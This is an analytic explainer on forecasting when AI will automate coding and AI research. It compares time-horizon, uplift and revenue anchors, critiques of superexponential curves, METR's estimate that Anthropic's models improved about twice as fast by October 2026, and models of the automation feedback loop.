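Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour, so some of the rapid growth between 2023 and early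 2025 may have come from crossing this easier range. This cannot explain all of the growth, because horizons kept doubling quickly long after they had passed 30 minutes.

### Exponential, superexponential and logistic curves

Let H₀ be today's horizon, T the time the next doubling takes, and t the time from now. The three curves that forecasters discuss most are:

Exponential: H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

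Superexponential: H(t) = H₀ · (1 − at/T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − a)

Logistic: H(t) = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

In the superexponential curve, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which adds up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of them. After 20 months the horizon has grown 96-fold, compared with 32-fold for an exponential with a constant 4-month doubling time. After 36 months it has grown almost 4 million-fold, compared with 512-fold.

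The usual argument for such a curve is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no maximum task length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which a plain exponential never reaches. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the time horizon measure, called this a good argument in a January 2026 note for METR, but added that there is little data on how quickly the trend would bend upwards. In data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

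A logistic curve bends the other way and levels off at a ceiling, K. Its growth rate is r(1 − H/K), so with a ceiling of 4,000 hours, a 40-hour horizon would be growing only 1% more slowly than an exponential, a difference too small to detect in METR's data. METR rejects the logistic because growth has not slowed, and because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. These are reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the trend, but they don't rule one out, and if the ceiling were below the threshold, the milestone would never arrive.

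### titotal's critique and the reply

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines models behind *AI 2027*. In the time-horizon model, Lifland and Jurkovic had each given about 40% probability to a superexponential curve, in which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As titotal pointed out, this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold the forecaster picks.

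A Reddit user tried starting the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The new starting point is 60 billion times shorter, which adds almost 36 doublings. At a constant four months each, these would take 12 years, but on the 40-month curve described above they delay a one-year horizon by only ten months. The forecast date therefore comes mainly from the assumed curve.

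Lifland and Jurkovic had offered several reasons for the curve, including that progress had sped up recently and that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one day to two. titotal replied that AI has far fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from, and that a recent speedup is compatible with many curves. To illustrate this, titotal drew two superexponential curves that both fitted METR's data closely, one giving an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain, and that it added a separate speedup from AI doing research, which made even its "exponential" version curve upwards.

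Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He agreed to drop one of the arguments for the curve, gave the 10% its own range in a revised model, and agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model's actual runs. He still disagreed with titotal on method.

The infinity is less of a problem than it looks, because the modellers switch to another method at their threshold and the curve only has to be good enough until then. The more serious objection is that the result depended on the 10%, which nobody had measured.

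### One parameter, two decades

In the AI Futures Model (AIFM), the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, in terms of the effective compute it requires. At 1, every doubling is equally hard, while below 1, doublings get easier and the trend is superexponential. In a February 2026 METR note on his simpler model, Kwa reported that changing this parameter alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

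A simplified version in calendar time shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, AC requires a horizon of about 2,000 hours, and the next doubling takes four months. The horizon must then double about eleven times to reach AC.

| Each doubling takes | Time for the first two doublings | Time for all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.6 months | 27 months |
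| The same time | 8 months | 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 8.4 months | 74 months |

The fastest and slowest versions are less than a month apart after two doublings and almost four years apart after eleven. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone extends more than one doubling in each direction, so measuring a few new models would not be enough to tell which row is right. By the time there was enough data to tell, much of the forecast period would be over.

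Kwa concluded that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter and left the measure out of his own model. He expected rough estimates of a more direct measure, such as uplift, to narrow the range of dates more than better horizon data would.

### How long a task stands for an Automated Coder?

The threshold is also a guess. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo set it at an 80% horizon of three years. He then cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change brings AC forward by about six months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the change brings AC forward by only two months.

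It is hard to say what an AI with a three-year horizon could do, because almost all of METR's tasks up to early 2026 were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether such an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or do the whole job with no feedback. He says there was no right answer, since METR had no tasks that involved a back-and-forth with a person.

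Forecasters try to allow for this by setting the threshold high, but the allowance needed may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. Raising the threshold by a fixed amount would correct for a constant gap, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, horizons on real work double more slowly than the extrapolated ones, and no fixed correction is enough.

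METR also found a gap in its own open-ended tests. In November 2026 its staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. An Automated Coder might not need these skills if coding is mostly work that a program can check, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would, because choosing research directions calls for this kind of judgement.

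### The uplift anchor

The AI Futures Model (AIFM) requires an estimate of how much effective compute is needed to reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Lifland and colleagues call each way of setting this number an anchor. Their earlier anchor was the time horizon, and in August 2026 they added coding uplift and revenue.

The three-parameter uplift model can be written as one formula:

months to AC = D · log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

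D is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, U_now is the present uplift, and U_AC is the uplift at AC. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift minus one must double log₂(19) = 4.25 times at five months per doubling, which puts AC in May 2028.

The next section covers how forecasters measure the present uplift. Their estimates differ a lot, which changes the projected date. If the present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study, uplift minus one is only 0.2 and has to grow 95-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 33 months. If it is 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey, uplift minus one has to grow only 6.3-fold.

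| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months from August 2026 | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 3.5-month doubling time in the fourth row is based on Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos, the newest model in the comparison, was above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct and only the starting level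 is wrong. The doubling time would be too short if the exaggeration had grown as enthusiasm for the tools increased.

The full AIFM's median uplift for AC is 32. The forecasters chose a lower number for the simple calculation because a company can give coding tasks to AI even when AI does them less efficiently than people, a possibility the full model leaves out.

Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift mainly because they are less uncertain about which value corresponds to AC. It is hard to judge, even in principle, whether AC requires a horizon of one year or ten, while an uplift of 20 has a plain meaning. They also think the growth of uplift minus one is closer to exponential, although they expect it to speed up somewhat near AC. It does speed up in the full model, because the share of coding that AI can do follows a logistic curve that passes 100%, so the remaining human work shrinks quickly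 towards the end.

Another advantage of uplift is that the forecaster extrapolates it over fewer doublings, so an error in the shape of the curve has less effect on the date. With Kokotajlo's numbers, only about four doublings of uplift minus one remain, compared with eleven for the time horizon in the table above. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the forecast falls from 21 months to 18. If each takes 10% more, it rises to 25. The same two changes to the time horizon gave 27 and 74 months. However, uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon, and the advantage shrinks if present uplift is low. At 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, almost nine doublings remain.

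### The revenue anchor

The revenue anchor assumes the leading AI developer's annualised revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue the company would have when it first achieved AC. Because the method relates revenue to capability rather than to time, it can allow for slower growth in data centres or for AI speeding up its own development.

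Revenue is useful because companies count it, but it is only loosely related to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. Lifland and colleagues expected this growth to slow and set their medians for current growth at five- to sevenfold a year.

The threshold is again the weak point, since no company has ever had an Automated Coder (AC). If revenue grows sixfold a year and AC corresponds to 30 times today's revenue, the company reaches AC in 23 months. If AC corresponds to 1,000 times today's revenue, it takes almost four years. Economic reasoning might rule out some values, but it leaves a wide range.

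### Do three similar dates confirm each other?

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three anchors gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo had set the parameters without looking at the dates, and he was struck by the agreement and took it as some reason for more confidence. Lifland and colleagues called it a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness but remained very uncertain.

Agreement among the three anchors is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Each anchor sets only how much effective compute AC requires. The same model then converts that requirement into a date, using the same assumptions about future computing power, research staff and algorithmic progress. If chip supply falls short of those assumptions, all three dates move later.

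The same person, Kokotajlo, also chose the parameters for each anchor, and his expectations could have influenced his guesses even if he did not calculate the resulting dates. Someone who already expects AC within two years is likely to find 30 times today's revenue a more natural threshold than 1,000 times, and a one-year horizon more natural than a ten-year one. In April, for example, he lowered the horizon threshold by two-thirds because one model impressed him, and that impression could easily affect a guess about uplift or revenue too.

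The forecast date also seems to depend heavily on who makes the forecast. Kokotajlo's August 2026 median date for AC, after weighting the anchors and adjusting for what the model omits, was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The three had the same data and equations, but their medians spanned more than two years.

A better test would have different people set each anchor's threshold without knowing the others' answers or the resulting dates. Without such a test, the agreement mainly indicates that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, and they could all still be wrong. In his August forecast, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's estimates implied three months later, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledged.

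## How do forecasters estimate how much AI speeds up AI research?

The 1.7-fold speedup that Kokotajlo had thought unlikely is an estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development, which is now the parameter that matters most. When AI contributed little to that development, forecasters could get reasonable dates for milestones by extending the trends in compute and algorithms. If AI already makes AI development as a whole nearly twice as fast, progress outpaces those trends and every later milestone comes sooner. Within days, METR's finding led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward.

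The speedup from AI is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without its own models. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from slightly below 1, meaning AI slowed people down, to 12. They differ partly because people measured different things.

### Three different speedups

Coding uplift, the basis of the uplift anchor, covers only writing and fixing code. Research labour uplift covers everything a researcher does, including thinking, reading and meetings. The acceleration of overall progress is how many times faster a company's AI models improve with AI's help than they would without it.

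Ryan Greenblatt defines labour uplift precisely in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. An uplift of 4 means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who work without AI but do four hours of work every hour. Having staff who work four times as fast is better than having four times as many staff, who would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate each other's work.

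The three numbers can differ widely at the same company. Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast and researchers used to spend half their time on it. If they keep doing the same mix of work, a week's work now takes 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.56 weeks, a labour uplift of 1.8. If they do more of the work that AI speeds up, the uplift might be 2.8. Greenblatt's model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, so with the same compute, software improves 2.8^0.55 = 1.8 times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress and training compute grows as before, overall progress accelerates by a factor of 1.4.

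### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure coding uplift is to have the same people work with AI on some tasks and without it on others. METR did this from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. That error of roughly 40 percentage points is the main reason forecasters distrust self-reported productivity.

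METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) stopped trusting its results, as they report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Both choices remove the cases where AI helps most, so the measured uplift is too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up.

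Time also became hard to measure because some developers ran several AI agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks for an hour while the developer moves between them, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes. The range of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo set aside when he chose an uplift of 2 comes from this second trial. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but call their data very weak evidence of how much more. The method also gets more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay people more to work without AI.

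### Asking the people who use it

Surveys are a cheaper way to estimate the speedup, and companies can run them on the staff whose uplift matters most. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become with it (value). A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project did not need a dashboard.

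The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three questions METR asked. The right input for a forecasting model is closer to the value figure, so a company that asks its staff how much faster they are will probably get too high a number. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The uplift anchor uses uplift minus one, which rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year. That is a doubling time of about seven months, compared with the five months Kokotajlo assumed. The respondents' forecast for the second year implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

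Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

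Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. The company's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. The 4x figure for Mythos came from a Slack poll of 130 people in spring 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff responding by emoji to informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work.

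Greenblatt thought that even 4x was very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also treated the 12x polls as very loose evidence.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*). People may find it easier to judge a concrete sacrifice than to estimate a speedup multiple by imagining months of work without AI. But the answers understate AI's total effect because they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing.

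### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa worked out what this implies for labour uplift, in a METR note that gives his own view and with which some of his colleagues disagree. The simplest version uses a standard production function from economics:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

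If researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and code output rises by a factor of M while other work stays the same, labour uplift is M^β. For example, if coding took half their time and code output rises eightfold, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes a specific elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra code can replace other kinds of research work. Kwa tested a range of values for σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work.

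| σ | Coding uplift needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Coding uplift varies almost fivefold across the table, but labour uplift hardly changes. If extra code is of little use, researchers write it only because it now takes very little time, and they spend the time they save on other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend most of their time on it, so a smaller coding uplift is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to Kwa's figure of 8.

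The result depends much more on β, the share of time spent coding, which Kwa set at half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. In the 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the amount of useful code increases only 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the estimated labour uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need because it is easy or fun to write. But if AI speeds up the rest of their work by 30%, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

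### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Trials, surveys and code counts all measure people's work, so forecasters need a model to estimate the effect on AI progress. METR also worked in the opposite direction, first measuring how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and then investigating why. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

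METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR took no payment. It interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models.

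The main published measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

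When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes any later growth look faster.

Unreleased models raised the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at about 1.7 before the latest internal models. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely.

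Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Few outsiders had expected such a large speedup. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the effect of AI below a factor of 2, but the private version gave this estimate with less confidence, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

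### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A trend can steepen for reasons other than AI, such as a new training method. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, one of the curves it fitted had a separate trend for reasoning models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72, close to the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues used.

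The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders cannot check the judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

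The 1.9 is therefore a public measurement, but it has a wide range and covers only tasks with clear answers. The 80% is expert testimony. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

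Models such as the AIFM take labour uplift as an input, so forecasters who start from METR's result have to work backwards to estimate that uplift. Cotra (2026) did this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the day after METR published its result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In this calculation, overall progress is growth in training compute plus growth in software efficiency, both measured in tenfold steps. Suppose each used to contribute half a step a year, for a total of one. If the total doubles to two steps a year and training compute still contributes half a step, software must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If software had provided two-thirds of the original progress, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be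 responsible for the whole acceleration.

Software progress requires both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour, the square of the speedup.

Diminishing returns raise the required uplift further. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Growth in hiring and compute used to make up for this. At twice the speed, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the number of researchers grows about as slowly as before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift might need to be about 10 after several months of this, though it could be substantially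 more or less.

If software provided half of the original progress, labour uplift before diminishing returns is (2a − 1)², where a is the factor by which AI accelerates overall progress. The squaring makes the uplift very sensitive to METR's estimate.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Software speedup | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest under other analysis choices) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
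| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 (80% of the measured acceleration) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 3 | 9 |
| 2.9 (highest under other analysis choices) | 4.8 | 23 |

The published benchmark data alone are therefore compatible with almost any proposed labour uplift. Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the 12x figure from Anthropic's Slack polls. This only weakly supports an uplift of 10, because the polls were about speed, and METR's survey suggests that gains in speed overstate gains in value.

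### More compute for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind and published objections on 22 November. His main objections concern the size of the uplift, except one about whether automated research would lead to AI that is superior in general, which is a separate question.

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for training, but not in the compute it uses for experiments, where Tadepalli argues that faster growth is very likely. When researchers can test more ideas, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more chips or moves them from other uses. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's uplift does not change.

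Cotra's calculation depends heavily on this. When labour and compute count equally, a threefold software speedup requires the labour uplift multiplied by experiment compute, measured as a multiple of its trend, to equal 9. The uplift must therefore be 9 if compute is on trend, 4.5 if compute is twice the trend, and 3 if it is three times the trend. An uplift of 3 is close to Kwa's estimate from merged code.

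If experiment compute had been growing threefold a year, however, three times the trend would mean ninefold growth in the year to October 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's total compute spending grew fourfold, so even with cheaper chips, experiments would have needed a substantially larger share of the total. Some growth above trend is plausible, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between Kwa's figure and Cotra's.

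In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates how credit would be divided if Anthropic had increased experiment compute in proportion to AI uplift. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. This assumes that the cost of additional compute stays the same as the company buys more. If it rises, the company buys less and AI's share of the credit grows, but Tadepalli calculates that it would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to restore AI's share to the full 80%.

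Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably count the effect of those chips as due to AI. But a forecaster still needs to separate that effect from labour uplift. Chip supply and money limit how long experiment compute can grow faster than its trend, while labour uplift can keep rising as models improve.

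### Would Anthropic rather lose 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli also objects that a labour uplift of 7, the figure used in the earlier explainer, has implications that few researchers would accept. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up using frontier AI.

The 98% figure follows if the output of research labour rises with the square root of headcount because people duplicate work and wait for one another. Doubling that output then takes four times as many people, and matching a sevenfold speedup takes 7² = 49 times as many. With AI, one forty-ninth of the staff, about 2%, would therefore do as much as the entire staff without it.

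The gain from labour multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Compute has an exponent of 0.45, so cutting it by a factor of 2.9^(1/0.45), about 11, would exactly cancel that gain and leave the company with 9% of its compute.

The same arithmetic in reverse converts OpenAI's survey answers into an uplift. A team that would give up 40% of its headcount has an uplift of 1/√0.6 ≈ 1.3, and one that would give up 30% of its compute also has an uplift of about 1.3.

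| Labour uplift | Researchers the company would give up | Experiment compute it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 2.8 | 87% | 72% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% |

An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%, far less than METR's estimate. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much. He also suspects that asking people for multiples inflates their answers, because someone who reports being 12 times as productive might not claim to be 1,100% more productive.

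The 98% figure is weaker evidence against high estimates than it sounds. It depends on the square-root rule, and if labour rose in proportion to headcount, an uplift of 7 would correspond to losing 86% of researchers. The square-root rule also implies surprising trades at modest uplifts. At an uplift of 2, the top of the range of medians in METR's survey, a company would give up three-quarters of its researchers to keep its AI. People may be bad at judging such trades, in which case their answers are not enough to tell whether high estimates are right or wrong. The OpenAI figure of 1.3 is also too low as a measure of total uplift, because the comparison was with using GPT-5.2 rather than having no AI. If GPT-5.2 alone gave an uplift of 1.5, the total would be about 2.

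Tadepalli argues that if AI uplift were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Google DeepMind's internal models had seemed weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its newest Gemini models have caught up on benchmarks. This argument is harder to assess because, as Tadepalli acknowledges, the gap between internal models may remain.

### Measurements that could settle it

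The most useful missing data are Anthropic's monthly compute for experiments, starting before October 2025. If that compute stayed on trend, the first objection fails, and a doubling due to AI would require a labour uplift near 9. If it rose to two or three times the trend, an uplift of 3 to 4.5 would be enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. To be useful here, the figures would have to separate experiments from large training runs and go back far enough to show the earlier trend.

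Anthropic could also ask its staff OpenAI's question, with no AI at all as the comparison. METR recommends asking managers about value, since they may judge their teams' output more soberly than people judge their own. Kwa would want to know how much of their time Anthropic's researchers now spend on code, and how much of the eightfold increase in code is padding.

An experiment would be stronger evidence than any of these answers. METR suggests taking AI away from some randomly chosen survey respondents for a month to test what they say they would give up to keep it. A company could do the same with whole research teams and compare how many useful improvements each team found. This would measure research output directly and avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI. The drawback is that the teams without AI would do slower research for a month, and the slowdown would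 be greatest if the large estimates of uplift are correct.

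## How do models represent progress that speeds up further progress?

An estimate of uplift applies to a single moment, so forecasters need equations to project how the extra speed affects later progress. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, but each improvement in software takes more work to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

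### The loop in eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's model for METR contains little besides this loop. It has three equations:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

dS/dt = R · S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / (C · S))^v)

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| R | Research output | Follows from the first equation |
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
| L, C | Research staff and compute | Input series |
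| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | Returns to labour and to compute | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1, and α is 12% to 35% of the total |
| β | How fast software improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How fast capability becomes automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E₅₀ | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

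In the first equation, people work only on tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do half the tasks, the company can put twice as many people on each of the others. Kwa assumes that AI's own work never delays the research. The exponents α and ζ are below 1, so doubling the staff or the chips less than doubles research output.

Dividing the second equation by S gives software's growth rate, R / S^β. As S rises, the same research output produces a smaller percentage gain. With β at 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, the company needs 57% more research output each time S doubles to keep software growing at the same rate.

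The third equation converts effective compute, C · S, into the automated share, f. This share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and then approaching 100% without reaching it. Going from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute at the middle of Kwa's range, 4.5 times as much at the low end, and 67 times as much at the high end. Better software raises f, which raises R, which improves software further.

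### Why 99% automation does not make research 100 times as fast

The factor 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of work automated, comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole job gets when only some parts speed up. If AI does half of a job almost instantly, the job still takes half as long as before. At 90% automation, people can put the effort they used to spread over ten tasks into one.

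| Share automated | Staff on each remaining task | Research output, with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.6x |
| 99% | 100x | 2.6x |

Going from 90% to 99% multiplies effective staff by ten, the same factor as going from 0% to 90%. The last column uses the middle of Kwa's ranges, where α is 0.21 and ζ is 0.69. Research output rises much less than effective staff because experiments still need chips, and compute has about three-quarters of the weight.

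### Steady growth, and the gap between 3.4x and 5x

If automation doesn't increase, software growth settles at a steady rate. For S to keep growing by the same percentage, R has to grow as fast as S^β, so the growth rate of S equals the growth rate of R divided by β. These are continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. For example, staff that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69, and compute that grows 2.6x a year has a growth rate of 0.96.

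growth of R = 0.21 × 0.69 + 0.69 × 0.96 ≈ 0.80

growth of S = 0.80 / 0.65 ≈ 1.24, or about 3.4x a year

Kwa starts the model with software improving 5x a year. To keep up that pace, research output would have to grow 2.85x a year, but staff and compute provide only 2.2x, and rising automation brings that growth to about 2.4x in early 2026. So with mid-range parameters, software growth slows at first, even though AI is doing more of the research. In Kwa's simulations too, software improves very fast but less than exponentially.

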